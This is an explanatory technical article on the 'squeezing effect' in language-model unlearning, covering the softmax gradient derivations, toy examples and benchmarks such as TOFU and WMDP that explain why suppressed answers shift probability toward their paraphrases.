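# The squeezing effect in language-model unlearning: how probability moves from forgotten answers to their paraphrases

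## What is unlearning, and what is the squeezing effect?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. For a large language model, the unwanted data might be a person's private details, a novel, or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Many methods start with a list of questions and answers that the model should forget, then train the model further until those answers become improbable.

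Unlearning sometimes removes the wording of an answer but leaves the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.2 1B, which had learned facts about a set of invented authors. When asked what language one of them typically writes in, the model had learned to answer "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Li and colleagues then applied negative preference optimization (NPO), a standard unlearning method, to a batch of answers that included this one. The model now replied "She mainly writes in English." The usual automatic scores showed a large drop in what the model remembered, even though both answers tell the reader that she writes in English. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning.

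This example alone is weak evidence of failure. English is a natural guess for a question asked in English, and a model that had never been trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might well have given the same answer. Judging whether the reply is a failure requires knowing what such a model would have said.

### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people rights to have their data deleted. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, but about whom a model can still answer questions. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The case concerned online court records, but it raised the question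 of whether the right also applies to AI models. Lawyers and policy experts told Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, that erasing what a trained model has learned is currently often infeasible.

Copyright is another motive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point to the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. A further motive is preventing misuse. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the hazardous knowledge would be safer even after such an attack, because it would have little to reveal.

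How much paraphrases matter depends on the reason for unlearning. A publisher that objects to a model reciting whole pages may get much of what it wants if the model stops reciting them. Someone who wants a medical diagnosis removed from the model gains nothing if the model still states it in other words, and the same is true of a recipe for a pathogen.

### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and must now remove the influence of one part of it, the forget set $D_f$. The rest of the data is the retain set, $D_r$. The cleanest solution is to train a new model on $D_r$ alone. This retrained model has learned nothing from the forget set, so it serves as the reference for methods that take less computation. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Xu and colleagues therefore call unlearning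 exact if the parameters it produces have the same probability distribution as the parameters that retraining produces. Matching the retrained model on a finite list of prompts is a much weaker requirement.

Retraining a large model for each request is prohibitively expensive. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) add in *MUSE* that requests arrive one after another, and they read the GDPR as setting a 30-day deadline for each. Practical methods therefore adjust the existing model, aiming to approximate the one that retraining would produce.

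The retrained model is also the reference for how much forgetting is enough. It still answers questions about people it never read about, and its answers are fluent, usually wrong and occasionally correct. Pushing the probability of every correct answer to zero would therefore overshoot. Li and colleagues set a slightly different goal, which is that the unlearned model should assign low likelihood to the forget-set answers and their rephrasings. The two standards agree for most facts but differ in cases like "English", where a rephrasing of the secret is also the obvious guess.

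The reference is often unavailable for real models. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may have entered the training data through records that nobody can identify, in which case there is no known subset to leave out. Benchmarks deal with this in different ways.

Maini and colleagues avoided the difficulty in TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. They fine-tuned models on all 200, applied unlearning methods to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, and compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on the rest.

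MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the unlearned model still recites passages or answers questions about them, whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, whether the model keeps its general ability, and how well the method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that is closely related to, or contributes to, dangerous work in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The 2024 conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. In typical runs, such as those in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the unlearning method trains on papers from the hazardous fields as its forget set and Wikipedia text as its retain set. It succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls towards the 25 per cent expected from random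 guessing while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, stay about the same.

Hsiao Yun-Hwa comes from TOFU, with the forget set at 10 per cent.

### How a model gives an answer its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

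$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The denominator adds up the same quantity over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities always sum to one. Take an invented case in which only three tokens could follow "writes in": English with a logit of 3, Mandarin with 2 and French with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training lowers the logit of English to 1 and touches nothing else, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Mandarin has more than doubled although its own score never moved. (In a real model the other logits move too, which complicates matters.)

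A whole answer gets its probability by multiplication. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} \pi_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i}),$$

where $y^i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y^{<i}$ is everything before it. Each factor is the softmax probability of one token, given the question and the answer so far.

Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, lowering the probability of one token can make the whole answer unlikely. If a stored answer has fifteen tokens, each with probability 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.46. Cutting the first token's probability from 0.95 to 0.01 makes the answer 95 times less likely, but each later token is still as probable as before, given the tokens that precede it. So a stored sentence can become very unlikely while the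 model's knowledge of the fact in it is undamaged. In the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case, the new reply begins with "She" instead of "Hsiao". Li and colleagues generated these replies by greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so "She" had become the most likely way to begin.

### Three objectives

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set. Its loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average log-probability of the answers to forget:

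$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that plain gradient ascent on the target passages made larger models forget them with little or no loss of general ability. But gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the target text, which can keep falling forever because it has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that each step can keep moving the model by a constant amount even after the answer's probability has become negligible, and they saw models collapse into gibberish as a result. Li and colleagues got a model that answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

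The obvious repair is to give the model something to hold on to. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the normal training loss on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The loss now penalizes the model for getting worse on the answers it should keep, but the ascent term is still unbounded and can come to dominate.

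NPO changes the ascent term itself. Zhang and colleagues took it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They kept the rejected answer and dropped the preferred one. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

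Its gradient is the gradient of GA multiplied, for each answer, by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree and $W$ is 1, so NPO pushes as hard as GA. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still receives about 77 per cent of the full push. A twenty-token answer in which every token has become ten times less likely receives about 2 per cent. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. People usually run NPO with a retain term.

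None of these losses includes any other answer to the forgotten question. They include only the sentence to suppress and, in the retain term, different questions. They therefore don't specify where the probability should go when it leaves "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English…".

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to one, so training that lowers the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others. The squeezing effect is the tendency of this probability to move to outputs that were already likely. In unlearning, these are often paraphrases of the original answer, which state the same fact in different words.

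The term "squeezing effect" comes from work on preference training. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) wanted to explain why preferred answers, as well as rejected ones, tend to become less likely during DPO. If every answer they tracked was losing probability, some other output had to be gaining it. They traced the gain to the combination of softmax with a training signal that lowers an output's probability, and showed that the output that was already most likely gains much of the probability the others lose. Li and colleagues borrowed the term for unlearning, which aims to make certain outputs less likely.

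Applying the squeezing effect to unlearning adds the claim that probability moves to paraphrases of the forgotten answer. Softmax guarantees only that some outputs gain probability, whatever they mean. In Ren and Sutherland's setting, the outputs that gain can be quite unlike the preferred answer, and the two suggest that this is one reason models repeat stock phrases after DPO. Whether paraphrases gain in unlearning depends on which outputs a trained language model makes likely after a given question, so the claim needs its own evidence. Li and colleagues conjectured it and then tested it on TOFU. Later summaries tend to treat it as a consequence of softmax. For example, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) goes straight from the fact that softmax must raise other outputs to the conclusion that NPO moves probability into paraphrases.

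TOFU supplies paraphrased answers. For an author named Carmen Montenegro, the original answer is that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and the paraphrase is that her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". Both answer the same question, so their probabilities count toward the same total of one, and the paraphrase can gain probability that the original loses.

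Paraphrasing a question changes the prompt rather than the answer. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) rewrote forget-set questions in 25 ways and measured how likely the correct answer remained after unlearning. One question asked for the name of an author born in Baku on a certain date. The correct answer had a likelihood of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was a "What is" question. Softmax does not connect these two numbers, because each prompt has its own distribution over answers that sums to one. Lowering an answer's probability under one prompt therefore frees none for it under the other. If the answer survives a new question, the more likely reason is that the training did not carry over to the new phrasing. This failure is fairly common and only indirectly related to the squeezing effect. In a November 2026 study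 by Microsoft Research, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, standard tests had suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results.

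## When one token is pushed down, which tokens rise?

The example with English, Mandarin and French lowered one logit by hand and held the other two fixed. During training, a gradient step against a forgotten answer changes every token's logit, and it raises the logits of the most likely alternatives most. These alternatives therefore gain more probability than they would from softmax alone.

Unlearning takes such a step at every position of the stored answer at once, but the derivation below covers a single position.

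### The push on each logit

Let $y$ be the token that the stored answer has at this position, and let $p_j$ be the softmax probability of token $j$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Now change one logit $z_j$ slightly. The term $z_y$ responds only if $j$ is the target itself, and then with a slope of 1. The term with the sum responds to every logit, and its slope is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. So

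$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } j = y, \\ -p_j & \text{if } j \neq y. \end{cases}$$

*GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on preference training, writes the same result as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, minus the vector of softmax probabilities.

Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to lower $\log p_y$, so each step subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient, where $\eta$ is the step size:

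$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

The target's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to the token's own current probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.2 rises twenty times as much as that of a token with probability 0.01. The rises add up to $\eta(1-p_y)$, which equals the fall in the target's logit.

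A step that pushes one token down can also raise others. Ren (2025) explains why in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that counts unlearning among the uses of such negative steps. A token's probability is a fraction, which shrinks if the top falls or the bottom rises. The bottom is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The exponential function is steepest where it is already large, so the most efficient way to raise the sum is to increase the highest logit. A small rise in a logit of 10 adds about 485 million times as much to the sum as the same rise in a logit of −10.

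Gradient ascent lowers the target token's logit less when the model is more confident in that token. Where the stored token has a probability of 0.99, its logit falls by $0.01\eta$. Where the probability is 0.5, the fall is fifty times larger. For preferred answers, *GAW-PO* notes that the few tokens to which a model gives low probability dominate the total gradient. Ascent on a memorised sentence uses the same gradient with the sign reversed, so it first changes the logits at the least certain words, where the model already had alternatives.

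Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the whole gradient by the weight $W$, which changes the effective $\eta$ but not the proportions in which the other tokens rise. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves a similar rule for reinforcement learning, where a penalty on a sampled token also pushes it down. There, every logit change has an extra factor of $p_y$, but the other tokens still rise in proportion to their probabilities.

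### One step on five tokens

Suppose only five tokens could begin the model's answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, with invented probabilities of 0.60 for "Hsiao", 0.20 for "She", 0.10 for "Her", 0.06 for "The" and 0.04 for "Most". Any of the last four could begin a sentence that states the same fact in other words.

One ascent step against "Hsiao" with $\eta = 1$, a large value that keeps the arithmetic simple, lowers its logit by 0.40. The logits of the other tokens rise by 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which equal their probabilities. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit gives 0.402, 0.244, 0.111, 0.064 and 0.042, which add up to 0.862. Dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities in the middle column below. The last column shows the result of pushing down "Most" instead.

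| Token | Before | After a step against "Hsiao" | After a step against "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao | 0.600 | 0.466 | 0.716 |
| She | 0.200 | 0.283 | 0.160 |
| Her | 0.100 | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| The | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| Most | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

When the step targets "Hsiao", all four alternatives gain probability. "Hsiao" loses 0.134, and "She" gains 0.083 of that, or 62 per cent, although "She" started with only half of the probability outside "Hsiao".

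The step against "Most" removes 0.03 of its 0.04 probability, yet "Hsiao", the most likely token, gains 0.116. The other 0.086 comes from "She", "Her" and "The", even though the step did not target them and raised their logits. Their probabilities fall because the logit of "Hsiao" rises by 0.60, far more than theirs.

For small steps there is a simple test of whether a token gains or loses. The change in a token's log-probability equals the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. (*STARE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives the softmax derivative behind this rule.) Putting in the changes above, for any token $i$ other than the target,

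$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\left(p_i + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\right).$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one token dominates and close to 0 when thousands of tokens are equally likely. In the example it is 0.415. With "Hsiao" as the target, even "Most" passes the test, since 0.04 + 0.60 is more than 0.415. With "Most" as the target, a token gains only if its probability is above 0.415 − 0.04 = 0.375, and only "Hsiao" is that likely.

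By the same formula, every other token gains probability as long as the target is the likeliest token. The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities, weighted by themselves, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which in this case is $p_y$. Other tokens can start to lose probability only after the target is no longer the likeliest.

### What Ren and Sutherland proved

The formula above is an approximation for small steps. Ren and Sutherland gave a proof for steps of any size in an appendix to the paper that named the squeezing effect. They replaced the language model with a simple softmax classifier with $V$ classes, which turns each input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix to get the logits. They held the features fixed and trained only the weight matrix. A gradient step on the weights then changes the logits by exactly the amounts derived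 above, with an effective step size of $\eta$ times the squared length of the feature vector, so the step can be large even when the learning rate is modest.

For each class $i$ they computed the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_j \beta_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the factor by which $e^{z_j}$ grew during the step, divided by the same factor for class $i$. The ratio equals 1 divided by the average of the $\beta_j$, weighted by each class's starting probability, so likely classes affect it more than unlikely ones. Class $i$ loses probability when the average is above 1 and gains when it is below 1.

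The target therefore always loses probability, and the most likely other class always gains it. When $i$ is the target, its logit has fallen and all the others have risen, so every other $\beta_j$ is above 1 and the ratio is below 1. When $i$ is the most likely class other than the target, no logit has risen more than its own, so no $\beta_j$ is above 1. The target's $\beta_j$ is strictly below 1, so the ratio is above 1. Neither result depends on the step size or the shape of the distribution.

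How the remaining classes change depends on the shape of the distribution, and Ren and Sutherland describe several trends. If all $V$ classes start out equally likely, the probability lost by the target spreads evenly over the others. Each of them grows by a factor of $V/(V - 1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the effective step size, so with 50 classes and $s = 0.5$ each of the other 49 grows by about 0.8 per cent. If the distribution is slightly uneven, the less likely classes tend to fall and the more likely ones to rise, which they summarise as "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". They do not prove this tendency. If one class other than the target holds nearly all the probability, every class except that one falls. The effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely, and a larger step amplifies all these changes.

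They then observed these cases in a toy experiment with 50 classes, a random feature vector of length 5 and a learning rate of 0.5. In the flat case, every class started with a probability of about 0.02. A single ascent step against class 42 cut its probability sharply and spread the lost probability evenly over the other classes.

In the peak case, the classifier favoured classes 5 to 11, and the step pushed down class 11, the most likely one. Its probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were already fairly likely, and the unlikely classes barely changed.

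For the valley case, they kept the same starting weights and targeted class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001. Class 11's probability jumped, while every other class dropped sharply, including 6, 9 and 10, which had gained in the peak case. Because the target's probability was already so low, practically all of class 11's gain came from other untargeted classes. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, which they suggest may be because the effective step size was larger. They expect the effect to matter in real language models even at small learning rates, since vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens.

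### From peak to valley

Ren and Sutherland focused mainly on direct preference optimization (DPO). Its rejected answers usually come from people or from another model, so the model being trained often assigns them low probability from the start, and DPO pushes that probability down further.

In unlearning, the target typically starts as the most likely token at its position, because the forget set holds answers the model has learned. Early steps therefore resemble the peak case, in which every alternative gains some probability. But training aims to make the target unlikely, and if it succeeds, the target becomes a valley while training continues to push it down.

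Repeating the step against "Hsiao" shows the change. Each row uses the probabilities in the row above it, again with $\eta = 1$.

| Steps taken | Hsiao | She | Her | The | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.283 | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.406 | 0.157 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.559 | 0.169 | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.707 | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
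| 5 | 0.009 | 0.828 | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.024 |

All four alternatives gain probability for the first two steps. By then "She" has overtaken "Hsiao", and "She" starts to take probability from the other three. "Her" rises from 0.10 to 0.169 and then falls to 0.097, and "The" and "Most" also finish lower than they started. After five steps, the model gives "She" a higher probability than it ever gave "Hsiao".

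The fall in the target's logit also grows, from 0.40 at the first step to 0.96 at the fifth, because it equals $1 - p_y$ and $p_y$ is shrinking. Ascent widens the gap between the prediction and the training label, so each step is larger than the last, whereas in ordinary training the gap closes and the steps get smaller. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the same fixed-feature classifier and includes a small example with three classes. After ten epochs of normal training on class 0, the example switches to ascent against class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained.

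With very small steps the five-token example has an exact solution. Let $q_j$ be the starting probability of a token other than the target. Before normalisation, its weight later in training is

$$\frac{q_j}{1 - s\,q_j},$$

where $s$ starts at 0 and increases as training goes on. For "She" the weight is $0.2/(1 - 0.2s)$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches 5. For "Her" it is $0.1/(1 - 0.1s)$, which reaches only 0.2 by the same point. "She" therefore ends up with all the probability, and so would any runner-up with a lead over the remaining tokens, however narrow.

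In this one-position model, with small steps, gentler objectives move the five probabilities along the same path as plain gradient ascent, but at a different speed. NPO multiplies every logit change at the position by the same number. Weighted gradient ascent, one of the baselines that Li and colleagues tested, does something similar for each token separately, with a multiplier that shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. When "Hsiao" reaches a given probability, "She" therefore has the same probability under all three methods. The gentler methods help only by stopping earlier, before "Hsiao" becomes very unlikely.

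Preference training partly offsets the rise in other tokens. Suppose DPO raises one token and lowers another at the same position, with equal force. The downward push adds $\eta p_j$ to the logit of each remaining token, and the upward push subtracts the same amount, so only the logits of the raised and lowered tokens change. GA and NPO have no upward push to cancel the increase at the forgotten position.

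Even in DPO the cancellation rarely lasts, because the two answers soon diverge and their later tokens follow different text. Ren simulated this with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, fixed random features and random training sequences. Upward pushes alone made the predictions flatter, while upward and downward pushes of equal strength on different sequences made them more peaked.

Some evidence from real language models suggests that the target's starting probability matters. Preference training usually trains the model on preferred answers first and then runs DPO. Working with Qwen1.5-1.8B, Ren and Sutherland added the rejected answers to the first stage, so that they would already be probable when DPO began pushing them down. During DPO, the answers they tracked then lost probability more slowly than under the usual recipe, and the model's most confident output ended up less probable. In a separate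 comparison, ten epochs of ordinary training before DPO, which makes predictions more peaked, led to a faster decline than one epoch or none. These results fit the theory, but they are only indirect evidence about unlearning because DPO also pushes preferred answers up.

### Sharing in proportion

A simpler account of where the probability goes appears in the appendix of a paper by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, which introduces an unlearning method called PALU. They consider a sensitive token $t$ and an alternative $s$, either a synonym or some other plausible token, with the second-highest logit. Unlearning, they argue, mainly lowers the logit of $t$ and does not explicitly change the distance between any two other logits. The remaining tokens therefore keep their probabilities in the same ratio to each other. As the probability of $t$ approaches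 zero, the alternative ends up with

$$p'(s) = \frac{p(s)}{1 - p(t)}.$$

The formula is right for the example with English, Mandarin and French, in which only one logit moved, and for a filter that blocks a single token when the model writes its answer. It does not describe a gradient step on the logits. Zhai and colleagues state that it assumes the update to the softmax denominator is uniform across tokens, but the derivative of that term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, which varies by token. One step against "Hsiao" raises the logit of "She" by 0.20 and that of "Her" by 0.10, so the gap between them grows.

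In the five-token example, proportional sharing gives "She" too little probability at every stage. The first step lowers "Hsiao" to 0.466. Proportional sharing would then raise "She" by 0.067 to 0.267, but the actual gain is 0.083, about a quarter more. The error grows with each step, and after five steps proportional sharing gives 0.496 while the actual figure is 0.828. If "Hsiao" disappears completely, proportional sharing gives 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, whereas small ascent steps continued indefinitely would take "She" toward 1.

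For the less likely alternatives, however, proportional sharing gives probabilities that are too high. After five steps it puts "Her" at 0.248, while the real value is 0.097.

Zhai and colleagues use the formula to argue that suppressing a word leaves a close substitute in place, and the gradient strengthens their argument. If the alternatives shared the lost probability proportionally, the model would choose among them in the same proportions as before. Repeated gradient ascent instead concentrates the probability on one alternative, so different samples increasingly begin with the same word.

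Whether that word preserves the fact depends on the position. At the start of the sentence, the runner-up "She" leaves the rest of the answer open. After "writes her books in", the most likely alternative to "English" may well be another language, and the same shift in probability would then replace a true statement with a false one. Zhai and colleagues allow $s$ to be either a synonym or another plausible token, but the failure they describe, in which the concept survives, occurs only when $s$ is a synonym.

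### Where the proofs stop

All these results assume that the features stay fixed and that each token has its own weights in a linear output layer. A step can then change each logit separately. In a real network, nearly all the parameters lie below the output layer and affect every logit at once. Ren and Sutherland separate the two parts with a decomposition of the change in log-probabilities after a small step:

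$$\Delta \log \pi = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}.$$

The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax normalisation. Between them, $\mathcal{K}$ describes how pushing one logit changes the others through the shared parameters. With fixed features and a linear output layer, $\mathcal{K}$ only multiplies the push by a constant. In general, it is a matrix with a row and a column for each vocabulary token, and it can also change the push's direction. Ren lists this as a limitation of the analysis, along with the possibility that the features, and so $\mathcal{K}$, change substantially during training.

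Li and colleagues apply the same decomposition to unlearning. They write $\mathcal{G}$ for gradient ascent as the probabilities minus the one-hot vector, with the same sign as in ordinary training. Their formula therefore describes ascent only if the learning rate is negative, which is how Ren and Sutherland write ascent in their appendix.

To see what redirection might look like, let the feature vector $h$ at the position change during training along with the output weights. Each token $j$ has an output vector $W_j$, and its logit is the inner product of $W_j$ and $h$. One ascent step of size $\eta$ now also moves $h$, which adds a second change to each logit:

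$$-\eta \left\langle W_j,\; W_y - \sum_k p_k W_k \right\rangle.$$

This term is negative for tokens whose output vectors, measured from the average, point in the same direction as the target's, and positive for those that point the other way. Tokens with related meanings often have similar output vectors, so the change in the features would push a close synonym down, while the output layer would push it up in proportion to its probability. The mathematics of softmax does not determine which effect is larger.

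Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied preference training with trainable features and found that the output vectors help determine which tokens gain probability. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They attribute this to the geometry of the output vectors. The result doesn't outright contradict the simpler account, since "Yes" may well have been the second most likely token before training. DPO, the training method used here, also pushes up the preferred token, which pure gradient ascent does not.

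The choice of optimizer also matters. The proofs assume plain gradient steps, but people commonly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, as Zhai and colleagues did. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, which on the first step leaves little more than the sign. If training used a single example and updated only the output layer, every token except the target would get the same upward push on that step, whatever its probability, and the proportional formula would be almost exactly right. In real training, each output vector collects gradients from many positions, so the usual size of its gradient is a poor guide to the gradient at any one position, and likelier tokens should again get more of the push at a given position. How strongly a real model squeezes therefore has to be measured, particularly for whole sentences, where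 the same parameters produce every word.

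## Why do whole paraphrases gain when one sentence is suppressed?

The derivation so far covers one position in one sentence. Once a paraphrase departs from the stored answer, the model computes the rest of the paraphrase's probabilities in contexts that do not appear in the training text. A toy answer with only two choices shows how the paraphrase can gain probability anyway.

Suppose a model answers the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language by choosing an opening and then a language. It opens with "typically" with probability 0.6, "mainly" with probability 0.3, and a refusal with probability 0.1. After "typically" or "mainly" it names English with probability 0.95, and after a refusal it names no language. The stored answer, "typically … English", has probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the paraphrase, "mainly … English", has probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The model therefore reveals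 the fact with probability 0.57 + 0.285 = 0.855.

Unlearning now trains against the stored answer and cuts the probability of each of its two tokens to 0.05. If the other two openings split the probability that "typically" lost in proportion to their earlier probabilities, "mainly" rises to 0.7125 and the refusal to 0.2375. The training text contains no sentence that opens with "mainly", so suppose the model still names English after that word with probability 0.95.

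| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "typically", English (stored) | 0.570 | 0.0025 |
| "mainly", English (paraphrase) | 0.285 | 0.677 |
| "typically", another language | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| "mainly", another language | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Refusal | 0.100 | 0.238 |

The stored answer is now 228 times less likely, but the fact's total probability has fallen only from 0.855 to about 0.68. The paraphrase gained 69 per cent of the probability that the stored answer lost.

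All of the paraphrase's gain comes from the opening. Suppressing "English" after "typically" made only other languages more likely at that position, because softmax normalises each position separately. A paraphrase therefore gains when unlearning suppresses the word where its wording diverges from the original. Suppressing the word that carries the fact instead makes false answers in the original wording more likely.

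In this example, proportional sharing makes the unlearning method look more effective than it is. If small gradient steps at the opening continued until the probability of "typically" fell to 0.05, the probability of "mainly" would be 0.87 and that of the refusal would drop from 0.10 to 0.08. The fact would still have a probability of 0.83, almost as high as at the start.

### What softmax does not supply

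When one sentence is suppressed, softmax guarantees that some other answers gain probability, but not which ones. Li and colleagues conjecture that paraphrases gain. This requires paraphrases to already rank high among the alternatives, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's generalisation in pre-training. It also requires that the suppression not carry over to the paraphrases.

The conclusion depends on both the original model's opening probabilities and how likely "English" remains after "mainly". If the original model had opened with "mainly" only 0.05 of the time and refused 0.35 of the time, the same unlearning would send most of the freed probability to the refusal, and the fact's probability would fall from 0.62 to 0.12. If the original openings stay the same but the training against "English" after "typically" also cuts its probability after "mainly" to 0.05, the paraphrase's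 opening gains as much as before. The model then usually completes the sentence with some other language, and the fact's probability falls to 0.04. In every version, the probabilities sum to one and the stored answer ends at 0.0025.

Li and colleagues tested whether paraphrases are among the model's most probable answers. They collected varied answers from the original TOFU model with beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial answers at each step. They sorted the answers by probability into the top 20 per cent, the next 40 and the bottom 40, and had an LLM judge rate how close each was in meaning to the stored answer. The judge rated the answers in the top 20 per cent closest.

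That supports the ranking, but the bands only order the answers that the search returned. A paraphrase could rank first and still hold a tiny share of the probability, and in the tree the size of that share determines how much of the fact survives.

Ren and Sutherland asked ChatGPT to reword each training answer in two ways, once keeping the meaning and changing the form, and once keeping the form and changing the meaning. Fine-tuned models usually gave the form-keeping rewordings higher probability, which Ren and Sutherland take as a sign that fine-tuning may be more sensitive to form than to meaning. If so, that complicates the explanation, because the most likely neighbours of a stored sentence would include many that keep its phrasing but change its facts. The comparison is shaky, though, because ChatGPT did not always follow the instructions. In the example they print, a rewording meant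 to change the meaning of an offer of help still makes the same offer.

### How a step on one sentence moves another

Whether suppression carries over is a question about the network's shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, which the previous section used at a single position, also applies when the text that training pushes on, $u$, differs from the text under observation, $o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\,\mathcal{K}(o,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u).$$

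As before, the loss residual $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $u$, and $\mathcal{A}(o)$ accounts for the softmax normalisation at $o$. But $\mathcal{K}$ now links two texts.

The push reaches the parameters through the derivatives of the logits at $u$, and the changed parameters then move the logits at $o$. Multiplying the two sets of derivatives gives the similarity term:

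$$\mathcal{K}(o,u) = \frac{\partial z(o)}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial z(u)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top}.$$

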